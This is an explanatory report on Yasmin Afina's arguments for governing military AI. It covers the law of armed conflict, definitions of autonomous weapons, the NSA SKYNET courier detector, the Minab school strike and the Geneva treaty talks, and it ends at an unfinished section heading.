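# Yasmin Afina's Chatham House work on governing military AI and autonomous weapons

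## What the work consists of and the law it starts from

Yasmin Afina is an international law specialist who works on the military use of artificial intelligence. She is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and was previously a research fellow at Chatham House, where, according to her UNIDIR staff profile, *Yasmin Afina*, she led the work on AI policy. Chatham House, formally the Royal Institute of International Affairs, is an independent policy institute in London, founded in 1920. Its paper *Towards a global approach to digital platform regulation* (2024), which Afina co-wrote, carries a notice that the institute has no opinions of its own and that authors are responsible for theirs. The positions described here are therefore Afina's, and in one case also a co-author's.

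Her argument concerns military AI, meaning any use of AI by armed forces, from intelligence and planning software to weapons. She holds that rules should cover the software that helps choose targets as well as autonomous weapons. She also holds that the existing law of armed conflict already applies to all military AI, though states need to clarify how, and that developers should build legal compliance into a system while they design and test it. She made these three arguments to a parliamentary committee in a single morning. She also argues, about AI in general, that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for governing it.

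### Publications and testimony

The Chatham House record on military AI is short:

- On 14 July 2022, after a Google engineer had claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, Afina (2022), in *Intelligence is dead*, argued that such alarm distracts from harms already under way. Most of the comment concerns civilian systems. One passage deals with the label "killer robots" and the military software that it leaves out.
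- On 30 March 2023 she gave oral evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023).
- On 7 June 2023 Afina (2023), in *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity*, compared European, British and American approaches to regulating AI, with nothing on weapons.
- On 28 June 2023 came the case against the nuclear model, by Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. Her co-author, Patricia Lewis, is a former research director of the institute.

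Only the Lords evidence is entirely about military AI. No full research paper by Afina on autonomous weapons is known from these years, so the known work consists of testimony and commentary. Her doctoral thesis at the University of Essex makes the legal argument at greater length.

Her longer Chatham House publications are on related subjects. In April 2020 she co-edited *Perspectives on Nuclear Deterrence in the 21st Century*, a collection of essays by Borrie, Rost Rublee and colleagues (2020). *Ensuring Cyber Resilience in NATO's Command, Control and Communication Systems* (Afina, Inverarity and Unal, 2020), published three months later, examines cyber risks to the networks through which NATO directs its forces, including its nuclear ones. It comes closest to this report's topic because one chapter covers the law on attacking command systems that serve both military and other purposes,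 or both conventional and nuclear forces. The 2024 paper is about regulating online platforms.

The author note to the NATO paper by Afina, Inverarity and Unal lists her as a research assistant in the International Security Programme who had previously worked at UNIDIR and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Her doctoral research was then on how far reliability matters in judging whether AI targeting is lawful. A later profile from HCSS, a policy institute in The Hague, says her finished doctorate was on the humanitarian-law considerations in developing such technology. Her attention therefore seems to have moved from the use of these systems back to their development, as it does in her advice to the Lords. She had returned to UNIDIR by 4–5 December 2023, when the speakers' list for IAI's *EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (2023) placed her there.

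Chatham House's *Humanitarianism and global governance in the age of AI* (2023) does not belong on the list. It was a panel on 30 October about AI and people caught up in armed conflict, organised with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the British Computer Society. The announcement names no speakers, and ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and humanitarianism at Chatham House event* names only one participant, the ICRC adviser Alexi Drew.

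Before Afina's comments, Chatham House had published a 2017 research paper by M. L. Cummings on AI and the future of warfare. A year later, *Artificial Intelligence and International Affairs* (Cummings, Roff and colleagues, 2018) covered the field more broadly. Chatham House (2018) summarized that report as a call to manage AI better in the near term, both to limit longer-term risks and to keep AI from reinforcing inequality. Afina's comments have the same near-term emphasis. The institute has continued to publish on the topic since she left, including a March 2026 comment that treats the war in Iran as a sign that AI-supported targeting is becoming normal (Chatham House, 2026).

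### The Lords hearing

Afina appeared as a witness with Vincent Boulanin, who directed the AI governance programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Charles Ovink, a political affairs officer at the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The session lasted just under an hour and a half and had no opening statements. The questioners included Lord Houghton, a former head of the British armed forces, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary. Several questioners were impatient with definitions and wanted to know what would work. Afina therefore made her claims in spoken answers, usually with an example but without the references a paper would have.

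Asked first about benefits and dangers, Afina gave the committee four of each. AI could improve a commander's picture of the battlefield, the collection of intelligence, and the modelling behind war games and training, and it could speed up urgent decisions. The dangers were hype about what the machines can do, competition that pushes products out before anyone has tested them properly, the difficulty of fitting new software into existing command systems whose users may not understand it, and technical faults such as biased data or a "black box", a system whose workings even its makers cannot follow. She said all the benefits depend on the system working as intended. Much of the legal argument depends on that condition too, because the rules on attack assume that the attacker has a fair idea of what the weapon will hit.

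### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what a force may attack and the care it must take. It binds both sides, whoever started the war. Boulanin named distinction, proportionality and precautions as the rules that matter most for autonomous weapons.

Distinction means a force may aim its attacks only at fighters and military objectives. A sentry may fire on a soldier who comes at the fence with a rifle, but not on a farmer who walks past it with a shovel. The rule also protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Boulanin told the committee that critics fear a machine might mistake a civilian for a lawful target or fail to recognise someone who can no longer fight.

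An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Under the rule of proportionality, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian harm against the concrete military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. For example, a sniper on the roof of an apartment block full of people is a lawful target, but a commander may not destroy the building to kill the sniper.

The rule of precautions requires the attacker to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as by striking a bridge at night when nobody is crossing. Boulanin suggested warnings, fences to keep civilians out of a defended area, and shorter searches for autonomous weapons. Searching for ten minutes instead of three hours leaves less time for something unforeseen to enter the area.

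IHL sets no ratio for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, and what counts as feasible depends on the circumstances at the time. It is hard to see how an engineer could write code for "excessive" that would hold in every battle. Boulanin said that states and the people acting for them, rather than weapons, comply with the law. On that reading, a person has to make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require, whatever the machine contributes. Boulanin presented this interpretation as widely shared, which is a weaker claim than calling it settled.

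Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine, before fielding it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties ban chemical weapons and blinding lasers, and then whether it would break any more general rule. When they approve a weapon, they often recommend how to use it lawfully, and these recommendations inform the rules of engagement that troops receive. Boulanin mentioned a related duty to provide commanders with legal advisers, who can help judge a particular attack, which a review of the weapon in the abstract cannot do.

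States have no duty to publish an Article 36 review, and most do not, so outsiders must take the quality of these checks largely on trust. When Lord Browne asked whether any review had found an autonomous system compliant, Boulanin could not point to a recent case. He had heard of American ones but had no evidence, and thought that two older automated weapons, the Phalanx and the Harpy, had "most likely" gone through the process. That inference is a little weaker than it sounded, because the United States, which makes the Phalanx, and Israel, which makes the Harpy, have never ratified the protocol. Either country would have conducted any review under national policy, not Article 36.

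### What counts as an autonomous weapon

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, and Ovink reported that they disagree over whether they need one. Ovink pointed out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define a nuclear weapon. Boulanin gave the committee a working definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can identify and select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Boulanin offered this as a tool for analysis and did not insist on it for a treaty, where definitions are political.

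On Boulanin's definition, the user of an autonomous weapon programmes it to attack a type of target, such as a class of tank, whereas an ordinary guided missile is sent to a particular tank in a particular place. The target's presence then triggers the attack, without anyone pressing a button at that point. The weapon still counts as autonomous if a person is watching and can call it off, so the category is wider than the phrase "killer robot" suggests.

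It also brings older weapons into the category. Lord Grocott, who found the discussion "almost academic", asked for an example of an existing weapon. Afina declined to name one and talked about software in use in Ukraine. Boulanin offered the Phalanx, a gun system on warships. When an attack threatens to overwhelm the crew, they can switch it to an autonomous mode, in which it detects and fires on incoming missiles or aircraft. Ovink thought the Phalanx fairly uncontroversial because there should be few civilians around a warship at sea.

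The Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1990s, is closer to what worries people. It is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile, built to destroy mobile air-defence radars. These are hard to hit because their crews switch them on briefly and then move. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source. Its user knows roughly where it will strike and what kind of target it will hit, but not which radar or when. According to Boulanin, early loitering munitions were meant to be "fire and forget", but later versions gained a remote link that lets an operator steer them or abort the attack. This runs against the usual story of ever-growing autonomy, as armies seem to prefer to keep some control when they can.

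### How machine learning gives its answers

A weapon can be autonomous without any machine learning. An incoming missile is fast and a radar transmits a recognisable signal, so engineers can write the rule for detecting either by hand. Much of Afina's argument is about programs that do learn from data and that suggest targets but cannot fire anything.

Nobody can write down a rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, in mud and under netting. In machine learning, developers instead collect examples, say 50,000 aerial photographs that people have labeled "tank" or "no tank". The program starts with arbitrary numerical settings, called parameters, and guesses a label for each photograph. A training procedure compares each guess with the correct label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the program sorts most of the examples correctly, and the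 developers test it on photographs they held back from training.

The program outputs a score, such as 0.87 for "tank", and somebody has to decide how high the score must be for an object to count as a tank. Lowering that threshold catches more tanks but also mistakes more tractors for tanks. A user cannot assume that 0.87 means an 87 per cent chance, because a badly calibrated program may be right only half the time when it gives that score.

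The problem is worse when targets are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program searches records on 100,000 people, of whom 100 belong to an armed group. It correctly flags 99 per cent of the members and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The program therefore flags 99 members and 999 other people, so only about 9 per cent of those flagged are members. The makers could fairly advertise it as 99 per cent accurate, but a commander who treated its output as a list of lawful targets would be at serious risk of breaching the rule of distinction.

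All of this assumes that the world resembles the training data, and in war it often will not. In a note added after the session, Ovink told the committee that military datasets are smaller and narrower than civilian ones, and that a program trained on a force's past operations may pick up patterns peculiar to those conflicts. Testing can only partly reduce this risk, because repeated runs of the same test may produce different results, Ovink said, and conditions in the field differ from those on the range. A few stickers on a stop sign can cause a self-driving car to misread it, and an enemy has good reason to look for similar ways to fool military systems.

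A system that kept learning after deployment would add a legal difficulty, because the weapon in use would no longer be the one reviewers had approved. Boulanin distinguished this from adaptation, such as a programmed response to bad weather, which reviewers can examine beforehand. Some lawyers would consider a weapon that changes its own parameters in the field inherently unlawful. Boulanin expected armed forces to settle for a slower process, in which the system gathers data on a mission, technicians upload the data afterwards, and the force tests and reassesses the system before redeploying it.

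## Which systems the rules should cover, and whether existing law is enough

Lord Clement-Jones opened the hearing by asking about autonomous weapons. Before answering, Afina asked the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee to widen the question to AI in general, including programs that inform strategic decisions or gather intelligence for targeting. Most of the software that worried her cannot fire a weapon. The four benefits she listed (a better picture of the battlefield, better intelligence, modelling for training and faster decisions) can all come from such software, as can her four dangers, which ranged from hype to biased data. Boulanin answered the question as asked and gave the benefits that military planners claim for the weapons themselves: speed, reach, persistence, precision and the ability to coordinate large numbers of them. Of these, only speed was also on Afina's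 list.

Afina argues that rules meant to control who gets killed have to cover more than autonomous weapons, starting with the software that collects intelligence and proposes targets. If a soldier fires at a person the software has picked out, and has no independent way of checking, the software has in effect made the choice, although a human pulled the trigger. An army could kill people this way and still obey a complete ban on autonomous weapons, because the weapon the soldier fired was an ordinary one.

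Lord Browne asked whether the committee should also consider "lethality-enabling systems", and Afina, using his term, said it definitely should. The output of such software helps decide who or what is attacked, though the software is not itself a weapon.

In *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy, Exeter law professor Aurel Sari describes the many steps NATO takes before anyone fires. Political guidance settles which kinds of target the staff may consider. The staff then find candidates, build a file on each, test the intelligence behind it and decide whether the candidate is a lawful objective. They nominate and rank the ones that pass, and just before the attack the operators confirm that they are about to hit the right target. Software can contribute at nearly every stage, and an early mistake carries into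 later stages unless somebody catches it.

Sari distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools by whether the system selects a specific target or only informs a human's choice. This works as a definition, but a program that narrows millions of people to a list of 500 has done most of the selecting, even if a human makes the final choice.

States can also exploit a narrow definition. Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford philosopher, made this complaint to the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee on 27 April 2023, four weeks after Afina's session (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). She said some governments had set almost science-fiction thresholds for what counts as an autonomous weapon, which left them free to build such weapons and call them something else. Another witness, Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute, described manufacturers who advertise a drone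 as fully autonomous, then say it has human control once it attracts publicity.

### The journalist and the courier detector

Afina's main example was SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) program for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. The agency's June 2012 slides, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), give enough detail to check how well the program worked.

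The analysts had the phone identifiers of seven known couriers and wanted to find strangers who used their phones in similar ways, among about 55 million identifiers seen in Pakistan. The program compared 80 features of calling and travel. Examples in a second presentation, which The Intercept (2015) describes, include trips between Peshawar and Lahore, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, a phone that only receives calls, and overnight journeys.

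To test the program, the analysts held back one courier at a time, trained the program on the others and checked whether it could find the one they had held back. They also ran it on 100,000 random identifiers, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. When they set the threshold so that the program missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random identifiers. They then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" to the training data, and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

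Even small rates produce large numbers when multiplied by 55 million. The last column below is based on an invented and generous figure of 1,000 courier phones in Pakistan, of which the program would find 500.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per 100,000 | False alarms in 55 million | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 | 10% |

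With 100 couriers instead of 1,000, even the better version would be right about once in 90 flags.

These totals are rough. One person may own several phones, so the 4,400 identifiers may belong to fewer than 4,400 people. The lower rate is based on about eight false alarms in the test, so the true rate could easily be half or double that, and seven couriers are far too few to reliably estimate how many the program misses. The analysts called the results preliminary.

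The slides also give no indication that the NSA treated everyone above the threshold as a courier. The analysts ranked the identifiers and looked at the top 100. Six were already under surveillance, about 46 times as many as a random draw would have produced, and the analysts concluded that they were on the right track. That is an impressive result for producing leads, but using the list to choose people to attack would be indefensible, because the NSA had not been watching the other 94 and the ranking could not distinguish a courier from someone who travels like one.

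Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, travelled like a courier because his work took him to the same places and people. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once. Among the identifiers that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one the analysts thought was probably his scored highest. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda, and Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had also interviewed bin Laden, called him first-class.

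Afina told the committee that the system had mistakenly identified a journalist as a courier. But the slide about Zaidan carries a number from a terrorist watch list and labels him a member of al-Qaeda, so the government had apparently listed him before SKYNET flagged him. The program matched an existing file that was probably wrong, and the analysts then presented the match as a demonstration of what the program could do. This is arguably more worrying than Afina's version, because analysts who check a program against their existing suspicions will never discover mistakes common to both.

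Nobody attacked Zaidan, who was still running the bureau in 2015, and Afina spoke only of what would follow "if" someone did. The NSA declined to say how it used SKYNET's results, so the public evidence doesn't establish that the program enabled anyone's death. But The Intercept reports that phone data often helped to pick drone targets, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, as saying "we kill people based on metadata." Lawyers also dispute whether carrying messages for an armed group is enough to make someone a lawful target, so even a perfect courier detector would not produce a list of people whom a force may attack.

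### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a harder test, because people died. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by the software company Palantir, reportedly helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Afina had named Palantir three years earlier, when Lord Grocott pressed her for an example, as a company reportedly helping to select targets in Ukraine.

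The cause is not settled. US officials cited in the press blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven was reportedly running Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

If the officials are right about over-reliance, Minab would be close to the case Afina described, in which the people formally in charge deferred to a program. If the cause was simply an old database entry, the software seems less to blame, since stale intelligence has led to strikes on the wrong building in wars without any AI. Even then, a faster process leaves less time to notice that a building has become a school. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though this doesn't show that each target got only 86 seconds of attention, because many teams work in parallel and may have prepared their targets long before.

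On either account, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have applied if a human made the final decision. That supports Afina's view that the category is too narrow. But it does not show that wider rules would have saved the children, because IHL already required the attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon's findings ought to establish whether they did.

### Where the category would end

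A rule for all military AI would cover uses ranging from target lists to spare parts. Boulanin told the committee that AI "as a category is not really helpful", because it is so broad and vague, and that it is better to specify the application or end use. He was answering a question about Elon Musk's call to pause AI development, not criticising Afina, but the objection applies to her proposal too. Regulators who try to cover everything tend to write principles that are too general for anyone to break.

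Lord Browne's phrase partly addresses this problem because it describes an end use. It covers any program whose output helps decide who or what is attacked, whether the program runs on a neural network or a spreadsheet. Afina mentioned reports that Ukraine used facial recognition from the company Clearview to identify dead bodies, which serves the duty under IHL to deal properly with the dead. That use is military AI, but it is not lethality-enabling. The same software would be lethality-enabling if soldiers used it at a checkpoint to pick out people to shoot.

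It is unclear exactly which programs the rules should cover, since a weather forecast influences which target a pilot attacks, and so does a program that translates intercepted calls. Afina did not tell the committee where to stop. One workable limit would be to cover programs that nominate, rank or identify particular people or objects for attack, which correspond to definite stages in the procedure Sari describes. The rules would then cover SKYNET if its rankings fed into strikes, and Maven if it helps to pick targets as reported, but not the weather forecast. Inspection would still be difficult, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot see what a military database is for.

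### Whether the law has gaps

Lord Browne also asked whether IHL, as states now apply it, is sufficient to govern lethality-enabling systems. Afina replied that the law exists and was written in terms general enough to cover any form of warfare, including futuristic ones. She was wary of calling it insufficient, because people could exploit the implied gaps for their own gain. She thought states needed much more clarity on how the rules apply, which could come through a treaty, non-binding instruments or other international processes. She warned that a treaty would be very hard to get in the current political climate, and pointed to how contentious the nuclear test-ban treaty had been.

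Her legal premise is widely accepted. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). In the GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, states provisionally agreed that IHL governs all weapons, past, present and future, "regardless of the technology used". Ovink took a similar view at the hearing, where he saw the question as less whether IHL is sufficient than how to put it into practice.

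Her warning about exploitation is weaker. States have often banned particular weapons without conceding a gap in the general law. They added a protocol on blinding lasers to this convention in 1995, and nobody now argues that IHL did not cover lasers before then. Negotiators can specify in a treaty that it restates existing law in more detail. The risk she describes arises mainly when a government says there is a gap and then fails to fill it.

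The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants more than clarification of existing law. According to UNIDIR (2026), he called in his *New Agenda for Peace* for a prohibition on lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and for regulation of all other autonomous weapons. Read strictly, the prohibition covers only weapons that are already unlawful to use, but it would still add to existing law. Under the Geneva draft, for instance, states should refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, whereas the rules on attack deal with their use. States should also limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, which is far more specific than a general duty to take precautions.

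Verity Coyle of Amnesty International rejected Afina's premise, telling the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that IHL is not sufficient because these combinations of sensors, software and weapons did not exist when states wrote it. This argument is weak as it stands, since drones did not exist then either and IHL covers them. Coyle's better arguments were that IHL applies only in armed conflict, while police and border forces could use similar machines in peacetime, when human rights law applies, and that IHL does not contain the complete ban Amnesty wants on autonomous weapons that target people, since it permits attacks on enemy soldiers.

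Lord Hamilton asked how that ban would apply to the Phalanx, the ship's gun described earlier. He pointed out that an attacking aircraft has a pilot in it, and asked whether Amnesty would take the gun away from the Royal Navy. Coyle first answered that missile defences already operate under IHL and then, when the chair pressed the point, that the ban would apply if the system was targeting humans. A treaty would have to decide whether to prohibit such targeting. Clarifying existing law could not settle the question, because someone who thinks it wrong for a machine to kill a soldier, even lawfully, needs a new rule.

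Clarifying existing law may also be a bigger task than it sounds, because Sari and the ICRC read the duty to verify targets in incompatible ways. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate the legal assessment to a machine, so users must be satisfied when they activate a weapon that every strike it might make will be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can verify a target that the weapon has not yet found. A commander can establish in advance that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but only the weapon can later determine whether the object it has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. On Sari's account, the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not accept. Settling this disagreement would decide which weapons armies may use, and the result could be called either a clarification or a new rule.

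The existing duty is easier to apply to software that only proposes targets, because a person is still there to check them. But it is unclear what counts as checking, and whether every such program needs an Article 36 review. The article covers new weapons and any new "means or method of warfare", and states differ on whether the latter includes targeting software.

### What the Lords and the government concluded

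The committee's report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out in December 2023 and did not choose between a treaty and non-binding measures that would clarify IHL. The members wrote that each option had its advocates and that the priority was to speed up work on an effective international instrument. This position is close to Afina's, but more urgent. The committee also urged the government to lead efforts to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

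The committee moved only part of the way towards Afina's position on scope. It asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and proposed one in two parts. Fully autonomous systems identify, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Partially autonomous systems have some autonomy in critical functions, which the committee said include identification and classification. This definition could cover targeting software built into a weapon, but it is hard to apply to a database on a separate computer.

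In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition and maintained that IHL already provides a robust framework for regulating weapons, whatever the technology. Ministers shared Afina's confidence in existing law but used it as a reason not to negotiate a new treaty, which she had not done. Boulanin had praised Britain at the hearing for pressing other states in Geneva to discuss how IHL applies, so the government could fairly say it was working on the clarification Afina wanted.

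### The Geneva talks

The expert group's mandate was to draft, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The chair reminded delegates of this when opening the first 2026 session in March, according to a United Nations transcript (2026). Views on the draft diverged sharply at that session. Several states pressed for binding language on human judgement and control, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) records. The group met again from 31 August and reported to the convention's review conference in November.

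Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. The ICRC wanted states to draft binding rules within a year. On the first day Russia held up proceedings by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed five years of discussion on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. They have two more years to propose regulations, which may be binding or optional.

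ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, a slightly firmer commitment than drafting elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but conceded that it might fall short. Campaigners were more critical, pointing out that most of the countries involved supported work towards a treaty. However, the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Afina's doubts about getting a treaty look justified so far.

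Even if states agree on an accord in 2028, it might not cover the systems Afina was most concerned about. The December draft applies to weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Unless states widen that description, the accord will not cover software that chooses an army's targets but leaves a person to approve each strike.

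## Building legal compliance and human control into the technology

Armed forces are already buying targeting software, while the Geneva talks have two more years to run. Lord Fairfax asked each witness before the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee for one recommendation to the British government. Afina said Britain should promote "compliance by design", which means building legal requirements into a system's data, design and testing before anyone deploys it. She said law and ethics are more often an afterthought in AI research.

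Afina reasons that developers determine much of what a commander can later know and control. They choose a program's training data, the objects it can distinguish and the information it displays. If they never trained it to distinguish a clinic from a barracks, the commander can't use it to tell them apart during a battle.

Afina (2024) makes the full argument in *Combat Code Compliance*, which is her doctoral thesis, not a Chatham House paper. She submitted it to the University of Essex in November 2024 and placed it in the university's repository in July 2025. She sets out to describe the law as it is, so she has to show that states already have duties during development, which is harder than showing that early checks are a good idea. She relies on Article 36, which expressly covers the "study" and "development" of weapons, on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure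 respect" for their rules, and on the rule of precautions.

Suppose an army fighting an armed group in a city commissions a program called Lamplight. The program combines satellite images, phone records and vehicle movements to score how likely each building is to be a command post and how likely each phone owner is to belong to the group. Officers decide whom and what to attack. Lamplight is a lethality-enabling system, not a weapon, because it cannot fire anything.

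### The training data

Lamplight's data may be wrong because it is old. Some Russian commanders allegedly invaded Ukraine in 2022 with maps from 1969, which did not show housing and reservoirs built in Kharkiv in the 1970s. Afina argues that if such maps had led them to shell a residential district, there would be a case that they had broken the rule of precautions, because better maps were easy to get.

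Data can also be wrong when people dispute what happened. In May 2021 Israel destroyed a tower in Gaza that housed the Associated Press and Al Jazeera, and said Hamas military intelligence was operating there. Journalists who had worked in the building for years said they had seen no sign of it. A program trained on the Israeli military's records would learn the official account as fact, unless somebody had recorded the doubts. The people who label the training data therefore have some influence over later attacks.

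Afina argues from cases like these that states have a legal duty to check datasets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take all feasible precautions, including in their choice of weapons and methods. In the ICRC's commentary, the article's phrase "military operations" includes activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, and Afina concludes that the duty covers intelligence and planning. If planners depend on software for their judgements, she argues, the duty must extend to how developers build, train and test that software. The army buying Lamplight would have to make its contractor remove errors from the data and keep it up to date. In her view, a state with imperfect data is not necessarily in breach if it has done everything it could reasonably be expected to do, but one that deliberately skips a feasible check to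 save money may be.

The last step in this argument is the weakest. A contractor who labels photographs three years before a war is not planning an attack, and the usual definition of "feasible" refers to the circumstances "ruling at the time". A safer version would place the breach at the moment of attack, because an officer who relies on Lamplight without knowing whether anyone checked its data has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The army would still have to demand evidence about the data when it bought the program, so the practical result is almost the same. But the state would not break the rule of precautions merely by building a bad dataset that nobody used.

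Accurate training data may still not represent the place where a system is used. A program trained on too few images of Bedouin tents may misclassify one as a makeshift command post. In parts of Yemen and Saudi Arabia, people fire guns at weddings, which a program trained on data from elsewhere could misclassify as the start of a battle. More data will not necessarily help. Afina cites a 2024 study of 14 models that process images and text, in which larger training sets made the models more likely to label pictures of Black and Latino men as criminals, by 65 and 69 per cent respectively. She concludes that developers must match the data to the people and customs of the place where the army will use the system, because a mismatch can lead to breaches of the rule of distinction.

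### Proxy data

Members of armed groups rarely wear uniforms or appear on public lists, so Lamplight must infer membership from proxy data, such as the places a phone visits. The NSA's courier detector worked this way.

Afina argues that using proxy data is not unlawful in itself, since intelligence officers have always relied on indirect signs and what matters is whether the resulting attack is lawful. She also suggests that the rule of precautions may sometimes require it. If an enemy tampers with the red cross on a hospital roof so that an image-recognition program no longer detects it, a program that also counts ambulances at the gate might still recognise the hospital. An enemy could also exploit proxies, for example by putting a playground outside a headquarters, and Afina leaves it to developers to make sure that proxies do more good than harm.

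Afina's main warning comes from a case that didn't involve machine learning. In February 1991 American aircraft bombed the Al-Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed hundreds of civilians. The Pentagon had taken it for a military command centre because it had fences and protection against electromagnetic pulses, and because of intercepted communications and military vehicles seen from above. But signs at the site identified it as a shelter in Arabic and English, and a nursery school, a supermarket and a mosque stood nearby. Afina concludes that the United States should not have relied on indirect evidence alone and should have sought other sources, such as human informants.

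She is right about that, but asking for many and varied proxies is not enough. Ten indicators that all reflect living in the same district are closer to one indicator than to ten. Some proxies are also very weak. Afina reports that Latin American states generally consider poor people more likely to belong to armed groups. If one resident in 1,000 is a member, and 60 per cent of members are poor compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, learning that somebody is poor raises the chance of membership from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.5 in 1,000. Lamplight's developers should have to show how much each proxy adds, and remove those that mostly identify a class or an ethnic group.

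### Targeting people, and who answers for the design

Afina asks whether an army can use software that helps to target people in compliance with IHL, rather than treating such software as unlawful in itself. She considers the legal problems broadly similar to those of targeting objects. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that fully autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of distinction to fighters without uniforms, because they could not judge a person's intentions. Afina replies that a uniform does not show that someone may lawfully be attacked either, since a wounded soldier still wears one, and that surrender requires an act, such as dropping a rifle, which a camera might detect. Developers would have to train the program to recognise how people surrender in the place where it is used, including the words they use, and it would have to change its assessment as soon as somebody surrendered.

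This answers part of the objection. A raised hand is visible, but membership of an armed group often depends on what somebody has done over months, and lawyers disagree about how much involvement is enough. Training Lamplight to find "members" means taking a side in that dispute, and its developers would probably do so without noticing. Afina leaves the definition to the organisations concerned. She also sets aside the objection that letting a machine select a person to kill offends human dignity, saying it concerns use more than development. Her case for developing such software is therefore limited to IHL.

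The state is responsible under international law for how its forces use Lamplight. Developers have an indirect role, and the state must bind them through its contracts. At the hearing, Afina suggested that companies which skipped due diligence might face criminal liability, which would give them a reason to slow down. The chair thought "slow AI" was unrealistic because it was against the interests of those paying for the research, and Afina answered that regulation could change those interests. Criminal law looks like a weak tool here because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, which a careless engineer lacks. Ovink added that firms divide the work so finely that engineers may not be able to trace the consequences of their own choices. A contract that lets the army refuse a badly documented program seems more likely to work than criminal liability.

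### Review and audit

States disagree about whether targeting software counts as a "means or method of warfare", so an army could try to avoid an Article 36 review by saying that Lamplight only handles information. The better reading is that software counts if it systematically determines whom an army attacks. Afina also draws on the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions, which applies however the software is classified.

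She argues that a single review is not enough. As she told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, approval does not mean that an evolving system will stay compliant. Technicians may retrain Lamplight every month, or lower the score a building needs to appear on the list. Even if they change nothing, families may move into an empty office block, and the program will go on scoring it as before. Afina therefore wants repeated reviews, with constant monitoring and auditing in between.

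She was less sure who should do the auditing. Companies have reasons to keep outsiders away from their code, and armies from their methods, but she did not want them "to mark their own homework". She left the question open, but one answer would be security-cleared inspectors who work outside the command that uses the program and can see both its code and its errors. They would still need the power to suspend the program, or the army could ignore their reports.

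### Acting on a probability

Suppose Lamplight lists 200 buildings with scores above 0.9. If the scores are well calibrated, up to 20 of the buildings are not command posts, and the officers cannot tell from the program's output which ones.

IHL does not set a minimum accuracy percentage. Commanders have always acted on incomplete information, and Afina accepts that neither the data nor the output will be entirely accurate. She says the minimum accuracy has to take account of what data exists and what the state could feasibly have done. But if a building normally serves civilian purposes, the attacker has to show that the enemy is using it for military action. If Lamplight gives a school a score of 0.9, officers should therefore investigate further and look for evidence the program did not use. Afina likewise wants people to put the output in context and developers to tell users which kinds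 of data the program can and cannot handle.

Lamplight should be designed to show the evidence behind each score and how old that evidence is, because a single number doesn't distinguish a well-supported score from a guess based on thin data.

### How much control people should keep

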